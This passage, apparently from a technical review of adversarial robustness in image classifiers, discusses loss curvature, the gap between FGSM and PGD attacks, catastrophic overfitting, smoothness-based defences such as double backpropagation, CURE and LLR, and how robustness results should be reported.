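| Curvature $\nu$ | Fooling distance at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The slope at the image is the same in every row. When the slope is zero, the formula's lower bound becomes $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$. For the loss $50d^2$, the curvature is 100, and a gap of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.1, as before.

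Upward curvature along the gradient makes the network easier to attack, and gradient attacks can still find the weakness. If the curvature is 10 and the gradient points along $u$, one step of length 0.5 raises the loss by 1.75, well over the gap of 1. A one-step attack fails when the gradient changes direction along the step, or when the loss rises and then falls, as $d - 10d^2$ does.

The quadratic assumption is a serious restriction. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and makes the logits piecewise linear in the image. The second derivatives of the logits are then zero almost everywhere, even if the slope changes abruptly a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore estimated curvature from the change in the gradient over a small but finite distance.

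Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a bound that doesn't need the quadratic assumption. It uses the margin between two class scores and the greatest curvature within a given distance of the image. With a slope and a margin of 1, the bound gives the same distances of 0.73 for a curvature of 1 and 0.36 for a curvature of 10. However, the proof requires twice-differentiable scores, which excludes ReLU networks, and finding the greatest curvature in a region is another hard search. For training, Mustafa and colleagues used the curvature at the image instead, which brings back the quadratic assumption.

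### The gap between FGSM and PGD

If PGD reaches a loss that is higher than FGSM's by some amount, $\gamma$ must be at least half that amount. A large gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD is thus a sign of curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 4/255, before and after adversarial fine-tuning:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
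|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

For the ordinary network, the accuracy measured with FGSM is at least 37.8 percentage points too high. For the fine-tuned one, the gap is 4.1 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that a simple attack works almost as well as a complex one on the fine-tuned network, even though that network is more robust. They also measured the curvature of the loss at 100 test images and found that fine-tuning had reduced it sharply.

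Qin and colleagues measured $\gamma$ itself while training CIFAR-10 networks adversarially at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps. They then tested each network with a much stronger attack, which tries every wrong class in turn:

| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
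| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The change between two and four steps is abrupt. A network trained against a weak attack can defeat that attack by making the loss more curved, without becoming robust.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255 and tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly at right angles. For roughly the first 22 epochs (passes through the training images), the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and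 gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which was small enough for Andriushchenko and Flammarion to look for the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. When they set its weights to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that were responsible.

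The timing also suggests that curvature comes first. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tracked a similar alignment measure batch by batch during FGSM training. The measure began to fall at batch 3,775, while the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated only around batch 3,825. After training at 8/255 collapsed, FGSM did more damage at a budget of 2/255 than at 6/255. The true worst case cannot improve as the budget grows, so the FGSM result at 6/255 must have understated the possible damage.

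Curvature can also change which of two defences looks better. Qin and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with one trained to have a low $\gamma$. The adversarially trained network was more accurate under a weaker attack (54.4% versus 53.3%) but less accurate under their strongest attack (48.8% versus 51.1%).

A small gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD is weaker evidence about the loss's smoothness than a large gap. If the loss is flat around the image but steep further out, both attacks can fail, leaving no gap.

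### Reading robustness off geometry

Measuring the shape of a defence's loss can't reliably replace attacking it, because finding $\gamma$ also requires a search over all permitted perturbations. Qin and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ with 50 steps of PGD, so their values are lower bounds. A high estimate proves that the loss is strongly nonlinear, but a low one may only mean that the search failed. The $2\gamma$ bound is proved for the true $\gamma$ and is not guaranteed to hold for an estimate.

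Averages also hide variation between images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares three networks on 10,000 ImageNet images, using a related measure of how far the loss departs from linearity. The average error was 0.0036 for an ordinary network, 0.000019 for one trained with a penalty on slope and 0.000008 for an adversarially trained one. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were 0%, 51.6% and 56.2%. This ranking agrees with the theory, and penalising slope evidently reduced curvature too. But in each network, the standard deviation across images was more than six times the average, so some images can have large errors even when the average is small.

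Some geometric measures describe the decision boundary rather than the loss. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) developed a corrected measure of the curvature of the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made these boundaries flatter, and networks with more curved boundaries were more vulnerable. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the clean accuracy. Still, a flat boundary doesn't imply a linear loss. The linear classifier with a margin of 3 has a perfectly flat boundary and a $\gamma$ of 2.7.

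*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that the network trained against L-infinity attacks lost the least accuracy under that kind of attack, but ranked last on measures of the geometry of its internal representations.

Durgule found similar loss curves for two networks adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and argues more generally that geometry is not robustness. The networks' average losses ended only 0.052 apart, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the loss curves come from runs at a budget of 0.1, which weakens the comparison. At that budget the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar losses.

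Durgule's result on gradient alignment is a bigger problem for inferring robustness from geometry. At the first PGD step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Judged by alignment, the network trained at 0.2 would look much worse, even though it was the more robust of the two.

A formula from Teymourian and colleagues suggests why. For a short step of length $\alpha$ in direction $v$,

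$$1 - \cos \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of the gradient's change that is at right angles to the gradient. Dividing by $\|g\|^2$ means that a very small gradient can swing round even when the loss hardly bends. Durgule offers a similar explanation, that training at the larger budget may have flattened the loss around the images. If so, low alignment in this network is a by-product of low slope. Because $\gamma$ measures the error in units of loss, a tiny gradient that changes direction barely affects it.

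## Defences that smooth the loss, and how they scored

Most smoothness-based defences change what training minimises. Ordinary training lowers the loss $L(x)$ on each image. A smoothness penalty adds a term $R(x)$ that grows with the slope or curvature of the loss around the image:

$$L(x) + \lambda R(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is very large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same output, which is perfectly smooth but useless. Values in between give up some clean accuracy for robustness.

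Smoothness penalties are attractive mainly because they can take less compute than adversarial training. Adversarial training with seven steps of PGD computes seven input gradients for each batch of images before it updates the weights, while a penalty may need only one or two.

A gradient penalty normally acts only at or near the training images. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists such penalties among the ways to control a network's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere. But a low slope at 50,000 training images doesn't imply a low slope elsewhere. These defences therefore come with no guarantee, and researchers have to attack them to find out how robust they are.

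### Double backpropagation

The oldest slope penalty dates from the early 1990s, when Drucker and Le Cun used it to help networks generalise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence. They minimised

$$L(x) + \lambda \,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The method is called double backpropagation because it runs backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, twice. The first run computes the input gradient, and the second goes back through that computation to find how each weight affects the size of the gradient.

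Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (images of letters). They compared the penalty with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one, and with adversarial training on FGSM examples at a budget of 0.3. They made FGSM examples against each network and tested all the networks on them, so each network faced a white-box attack and several transfer attacks.

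The penalised networks did well against transferred examples. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, but the penalty generally did better at larger ones. This comparison favoured the penalty somewhat, because Ross and Doshi-Velez had chosen $\lambda$ based on the networks' accuracy on transferred FGSM examples in a validation set.

The penalised networks did much worse against examples made for them. Ross and Doshi-Velez write that these networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". The examples also fooled all the other networks equally well. FGSM takes a single step, so a defence that fails against it in a white-box test is unlikely to withstand PGD.

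They did not report accuracy under iterative attacks because they judged it a poor measure for the penalised networks. The perturbed images often looked more like the attacker's target class than the original class, so they ran a small study with 11 people instead. Their objection is fair when the attack can change the image by any amount. With a small fixed budget, the perturbed digit would still look like the original, and accuracy would be meaningful.

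On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results against white-box FGSM and ordinary transferred examples. The two defences evidently do different things. They also failed on different images when tested on FGSM examples generated against normal and adversarially trained networks.

### A finite-difference version

Double backpropagation is slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced it with a finite difference, which estimates the slope from the loss at two nearby points:

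$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \left(\frac{L(x + hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

Here $d$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $h$ is a small step, set to 0.01. One ordinary backward pass finds $d$. The training step then treats $d$ as a constant, so a second ordinary pass is enough to update the weights. On networks for CIFAR-10, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

Finlay and Oberman also matched the penalty to the threat model, using the gradient norm that determines FGSM's predicted gain, which is L2 for an L2 budget and L1 for an L-infinity budget. The L1 norm of a CIFAR-10 gradient can be anywhere from 1 to 55 times its L2 norm. For L-infinity attacks, they penalised the squared L1 norm, which they estimated by taking $d$ along the sign of the gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez had penalised the L2 norm and then attacked under an L-infinity budget.

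The finite difference has the useful side effect of making training penalise upward curvature too. If the loss is quadratic along $d$, with slope $s$ and curvature $c$, the estimate is $s + ch/2$ instead of $s$. With $h = 0.01, however, the step changes each colour value by only about 0.05/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a hundredth of a budget of 8/255, so the penalty does not measure how the loss behaves further out.

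Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found it for most images, but one of the others did better on a significant share. This was a stronger test than PGD alone. Their error rates for CIFAR-10 convert to these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
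|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Slope penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Slope penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

The network trained with the stronger penalty is nearly as robust as the best one at 2/255 and takes about half as long to train, but it is clearly less robust at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman write that adversarial training was better by about 5%, which fits the 4.8-point lead at 8/255 of the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 leads by 12.7 points, although its clean accuracy is 7.3 points lower than the penalised network's.

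Finlay and Oberman also estimated an upper limit on the error rate from the size of the gradient and the error of the linear approximation. For the network with $\lambda = 1$, the estimated limit at 8/255 was 55.3%, but their attacks caused an error rate of 58.7%. The estimate missed some of the nonlinearity, and they acknowledge that it fails on some images.

On ImageNet, the penalty raised training time from 20 to 34 hours on four GPUs. Finlay and Oberman counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. By that lenient standard, accuracy at 2/255 rose from 9.8% to 47.2%, but at 8/255 it was only 4.1%. They used the L2 penalty for these networks, which may have hurt the L-infinity results. They didn't have the resources to train an adversarial baseline.

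### Gradient-norm training on ImageNet

For several years, these results supported the common view that slope penalties were cheap but much weaker than adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, from 2024, challenged it with a very similar penalty:

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 .$$

The network receives images whose colour values have been divided by $\sigma = 0.225$, so a change of $\epsilon$ in the original image changes the network's input by $\epsilon/\sigma$. The penalty is therefore 1.2 times the increase in loss that FGSM predicts. Unlike adversarial training, the method never computes the loss on a perturbed image.

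The experiment used a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, which had already had ordinary training on ImageNet. A further 100 epochs with the penalty gave these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

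The penalty scores below adversarial training by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The adversarial baseline was trained only at 4/255, so the gaps at the smaller budgets might be wider against networks trained for them.

A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 37% less than the 2.94 seconds with adversarial training. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds. The saving is modest because the adversarial baseline used only three PGD steps and the penalty still needs double backpropagation.

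The gap probably widens with the budget because the penalty acts only on the unperturbed image. Measurements at unperturbed images would miss the difference between the two robust networks, because their loss geometry there is almost the same. Their average L2 gradient norms are both 0.31, and their largest curvatures average 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one. Along the direction of a PGD attack, however, the slope and curvature soon grow faster in the penalised network, and its loss, which starts slightly lower, ends higher.

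Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 narrowed the gap slightly, increasing accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowering clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Another variant started from the adversarially trained network and applied the penalty at adversarial images. After one epoch it reached 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training alone, but it lost the method's main advantage of not needing an attack.

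The evaluation included several checks for gradient masking. PGD with 100 steps left the penalised network with 54% accuracy, and doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components raised its success rate by only 0.02%. Examples made by running the same PGD attack on the adversarially trained network left the penalised one with 63.59% accuracy. These transferred examples did less damage than the direct attack, whereas one would expect them to do more if the penalty had merely hidden useful gradients.

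Training on FGSM examples also takes little compute, but in the same setting it suffered catastrophic overfitting after epoch 43. At epoch 57, accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Gradient-norm training did not collapse, even though it relies on the same linear approximation. One likely reason is that its penalty falls only when the gradient itself gets smaller, while the loss on FGSM examples can fall when the gradient points in a misleading direction.

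On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network trained with the penalty had 77.74% clean accuracy, 46.66% under PGD and 39.60% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training reached 48.85% under PGD and 42.05% under AutoAttack, 2.45 points more than the penalty, but this baseline was weak, with only 69.81% clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a network with the same type of architecture, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, that has higher accuracy than the penalised network both on clean images (79.84%) and under AutoAttack (43.93%).

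Another experiment suggests that slope is not the whole explanation. A penalty that aligned the gradient of a class score with the image's edges, without limiting the gradient's size, gave 35.02% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, far below the slope penalty's 51.58% but far above zero.

### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier attempts had penalised nearly the same quantity with much less success. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* traces the difference mainly to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU and SiLU have a similar shape but bend gradually.

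To reduce a slope penalty, training needs the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. A single unit with activation $\phi$ and output $v\,\phi(wx + b)$ has slope $vw\,\phi'(wx + b)$ with respect to $x$. If $vw = 50$ and $wx + b = -0.01$, a ReLU unit's slope is exactly zero, and so is the derivative of that slope with respect to $b$, so the penalty has nothing to correct. But a tiny change in $x$ can switch the unit on, and the slope then jumps to 50.

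With GELU, the slope at the same point is already about 25 and changes smoothly with $b$. The penalty therefore rises before the input reaches the steep region, and training can move the unit away from the input or shrink $v$ and $w$.

A ReLU network can still reduce its slopes by shrinking weights, but training has no information about which units are about to switch. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* explains in terms of optimisation that the gradients of a ReLU network change abruptly, so a small training step in the direction that should lower the penalty is not guaranteed to lower it.

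To measure the effect, the paper took one pretrained network, a ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, and trained each version with the same settings. These are the ImageNet accuracies, with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
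| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by 1 point with adversarial training. The clean accuracy of the ReLU network trained with the penalty also collapsed, so the training itself had failed, rather than producing an accurate network that only appeared robust. Training with smooth activations could still crash if the learning rate was too high at the start or if the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes to the gradients.

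The problem is worse for penalties on the exact second derivatives of the logits, because these derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which applies such a penalty to stop classifiers from relying on misleading cues, uses GELU for that reason.

Finlay and Oberman nevertheless got useful robustness from ReLU networks. Their finite difference compares the loss at two points, and the loss is continuous even where its gradient jumps. If a unit switches on between the two points, the difference includes part of the effect. That may be why their training succeeded, although they also used a different dataset, architecture and penalty strength.

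Adversarial training gains little from smooth activations, which is consistent with its not needing the derivative of the input gradient. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) argue in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that it benefits from low curvature rather than smoothness as such. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several activations. By the end of training, the ReLU network had 82.5% robust accuracy on the training images and 49.3% on the test images. With SiLU, the figures were 56.2% and 48.9%.

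The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 33 points to 7, but only because training accuracy fell; test accuracy also fell slightly. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished training well ahead, at 24.3% against 18.8%. But the versions of the two networks that did best on validation images during training scored 25.8% and 25.9%, so switching to SiLU gains almost nothing if training stops at the right time. Singla and colleagues also found that a variant of ReLU with a gentler corner prevented this overfitting, even though it isn't smooth.

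### CURE, a penalty on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the loss less curved. To test whether the lower curvature causes the robustness or just accompanies it, they trained networks directly for low curvature, using a method they call CURE (curvature regularisation).

Their starting point was $H$, the Hessian of the loss. To make all its eigenvalues small, one can penalise the sum of their squares. This equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random directions $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a small step $h$, the product $Hz$ is approximately the change in the gradient, divided by $h$:

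$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

Estimating the average would take many random directions, each with its own backward pass. But the Hessian has only a few large eigenvalues, and the gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore used just one direction, along the sign of the gradient. Their penalty is

$$R(x) = \|\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))\|}.$$

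This is the direction of the FGSM step. The method trains the network so that the gradient at the shifted image is nearly the same as at the original image, whereas in FGSM training the network learns to classify the shifted image correctly.

The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, and CURE needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning on an ordinary network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a strong attack takes around ten backward passes, and adversarial training has to run it from the start.

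On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under 20 steps of PGD, they reported:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet | PGD, ResNet-18 | PGD, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

CURE trails adversarial training by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger one. On SVHN, at a budget of 12/255, CURE achieved 28.4% accuracy, compared with a previously published 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may also control features of the loss beyond its second derivatives, or that they had not found the best settings for CURE.

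During fine-tuning, the measured curvature fell as accuracy under PGD rose, which is good evidence that reducing curvature can make a network more robust. Curvature may not be the only cause, because with the cross-entropy loss, training that keeps the loss low and nearly linear tends to reduce its slope as well.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. The WideResNet's accuracy was 41.1% under both 40 and 100 steps of PGD, barely lower than under 20 steps. Its accuracy was higher, at 44.5%, under SPSA, an attack that estimates the direction of increasing loss from loss values alone, so using the gradient made the attack stronger.

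These checks were careful for 2018, but the reported accuracy was still too high. RobustBench now lists the CURE network at 38.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.6 points below its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. The leaderboard labels it a ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy of 83.11% matches the WideResNet in the paper. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell from 45.8% to 44.04%, so the gap between the two defences grew from 4.4 points to 5.5.

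Part of CURE's original accuracy deficit came from how the network was trained rather than from the penalty. Qin and colleagues retrained it with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and a different learning-rate schedule. Their version had 45.4% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 37.6% for a network published with the original method. They credit most of the improvement in their retrained baselines to the learning-rate schedule, though the smooth activation may have contributed.

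### LLR, a penalty on departures from linearity

CURE measures curvature along one direction chosen in advance. The local linearity regulariser, or LLR, searches the whole permitted region for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is most wrong. It penalises both parts of Qin and colleagues' bound on the change in loss, the local linearity measure $\gamma$ and the slope term $|g \cdot \delta|$, where $g$ is the input gradient:

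$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,|g \cdot \delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}| .$$

Here $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the perturbation with the largest linearisation error. PGD finds it by maximising that error instead of the loss. LLR therefore includes an inner search, as adversarial training does, and saves time only if that search can be short.

A short search during training seems to be enough when $\gamma$ is penalised. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with two PGD steps and then attacked them at 8/255. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 0% with adversarial training and 44.5% with the penalty on $\gamma$ alone. With a single training step, the penalty also failed, and accuracy was 1.6%. LLR directly penalises the curvature that makes a weak search fail on an adversarially trained network.

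The slope term raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.4% to 51.1% under the strongest attack. The gain was larger on ImageNet, from 41.3% to 47.0%, but under a somewhat weaker attack.

For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, all the networks had the same architecture, WideResNet-28-8, and softplus activations. One of the baselines is TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. Accuracy at 8/255 was:

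| Training | Clean | FGSM-20 | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Despite its name, FGSM-20 is a form of PGD that takes 20 signed steps of $\epsilon/10$. Qin and colleagues describe it as commonly used but label it weak. The untargeted attack takes 200 steps from each of 20 starting points to raise the highest wrong logit above the correct one. The multi-targeted attack does this separately for every wrong class and succeeds if any attempt does.

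Adversarial training scores 2.5 points higher than LLR under FGSM-20, a 20-step PGD attack, but 2.3 points lower under the multi-targeted attack, where it also scores below TRADES. Testing with 20-step PGD alone would therefore have led evaluators to choose the wrong defence.

More steps and restarts alone would not have corrected the ranking. Adversarial training still leads by a point under the untargeted attack, which computes about 4,000 gradients per image. The order changes only when the attacker targets each wrong class in turn. The untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong class is currently closest, and on the adversarially trained network that is often not the easiest to reach. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training may involve some gradient masking.

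The larger LLR network, a WideResNet-40-8, was 52.81% accurate under the multi-targeted attack. RobustBench later measured 52.84% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images in 10,000. Among smoothness penalties, this is the clearest case of a published score that later testing confirmed, because the original evaluation was about as strong as AutoAttack. CURE's evaluation, which relied on PGD and SPSA, was weaker.

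In 2019, LLR matched the best results on CIFAR-10. RobustBench now ranks it 69th, 21 points behind the first-place network, which has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. That network is much larger and was adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, so the difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

LLR's advantage in training speed was greatest on ImageNet. At 4/255, it used two PGD steps where the adversarial baseline used 30, and it trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 TPU cores. It was also more accurate, scoring 47.0% under the untargeted attack and 72.7% on clean images, against 39.7% and 69.2% for the baseline.

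Qin and colleagues tested these networks on only 1,000 images, but a lead of 7.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. They left out the multi-targeted attack because trying all the wrong classes could take days on 50 GPUs. If the ImageNet networks behaved like the CIFAR-10 ones, that attack would have lowered accuracy more for adversarial training than for LLR.

At a budget of 16/255, LLR lost its lead over adversarial training, with 6.1% accuracy under attack against 6.3%. It also needed ten PGD steps, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%. Qin and colleagues think this budget is too large, because some of their perturbed images contained faint but visible parts of objects from other classes.

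The activation function also affected accuracy. Qin and colleagues used softplus because LLR assumes a smooth loss. On the larger architecture, softplus also raised the adversarial baseline from 46.9% with ReLU to 49.8%. It did not help TRADES, which scored 50.8% with ReLU and 50.5% with softplus. Comparing a softplus LLR network with a ReLU baseline would therefore have overstated the effect of the LLR penalty by about three percentage points.

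### Newer and cheaper penalties

Later work has tried to avoid both the inner search and the extra backward passes. Teymourian and colleagues describe a penalty by Rocamora and colleagues (2024), called ELLE, that uses only values of the loss. It picks two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget and a point $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$ on the line between them, then penalises

$$\big|\,L(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,L(x_a) - \alpha\,L(x_b)\,\big|^2 .$$

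If the loss is linear along that line, the penalty is zero. If it is quadratic, the quantity inside the bars has size $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)\,|v^\top H v|$, where $v = x_a - x_b$, so the penalty measures curvature along a random direction.

ELLE takes three forward passes and needs no input gradient. However, the random directions it uses mostly miss the few in which the loss bends sharply, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had avoided random directions. The penalty also does not penalise slope. Researchers therefore add it to FGSM training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, rather than using it as a defence on its own. Teymourian and colleagues report that it prevents this overfitting even with large perturbation budgets and long training, but that setting the penalty's weight too high can make the network's parameters overflow.

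*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the slope of the logits instead of the slope of the loss. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual logits. The two-to-infinity norm of this matrix is the L2 length of its longest row, so the penalty targets the steepest logit. Computing the whole Jacobian of a deep network would take too much time and memory, so the method estimates the norm from a few products of the matrix with vectors, each taking about as much computation as a backward pass. Updating the penalty only once every few training steps makes the added time negligible, and the paper reports that this version still outperforms the other methods tested.

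*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids input gradients by penalising a compact approximation of how the network responds to its input. With fixed weights, the penalty improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 1–2%, so the method adjusts one of the weights during training. The defended networks were all trained against L2 perturbations, so their L-infinity results measure how well the protection transfers to another norm, which makes them hard to compare with those of CURE or LLR.

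Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, penalises how fast the network's successive derivatives grow, going beyond second derivatives. In experiments on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy dataset, the penalty produced a flatter network with better-calibrated confidence. Neither result establishes robustness, because a network can be flat at the images and steep nearby.

None of these newer penalties has an entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. The two-to-infinity penalty's robustness scores come from FGSM and PGD, and two earlier defences scored lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, CURE by 2.6 points and the gradient-norm network on CIFAR-10 by 7.1.

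## Fixed budgets and accuracy across epsilon values

Most papers report robust accuracy in a table with one row per defence and one column per attack, all at a single budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested eight CIFAR-10 classifiers at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Five of them scored as follows:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
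| Ordinary | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble with diverse predictions | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| On a provable bound, at 2/255 | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is the repeated FGSM step of Kurakin and colleagues, which amounts to PGD without the random start.

### What a results table must state

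The choice of attack can decide the comparison. The ensemble ties with adversarial training under FGSM but trails it by 36 points under BIM. The attack's settings also matter. Mądry and colleagues released the adversarially trained network used here, and their 20-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 45.8%, 2.5 points lower than under BIM. A table therefore needs to list the numbers of steps and restarts, the step size and the loss that the attack maximises.

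Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every setting and how they chose it. They would rather see a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, than a long table of near-duplicates. They also want comparisons with earlier defences to use the lowest accuracy measured so far. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack cut that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

Sampling error depends on the number of test images. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet. The error in the difference between two defences' accuracies is usually smaller when both are tested on the same images.

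Some papers report the attack's success rate instead of robust accuracy. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues calculate this rate over the images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. By this definition, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy has 40% robust accuracy when the attack's success rate is 50%.

Clean accuracy belongs in the table because a defence may reduce it by more than the added robustness justifies. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. RobustBench lists clean accuracy for each defence, but *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises the leaderboard for having no ordinary networks as a reference, which makes the loss hard to see.

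### The pixel scale

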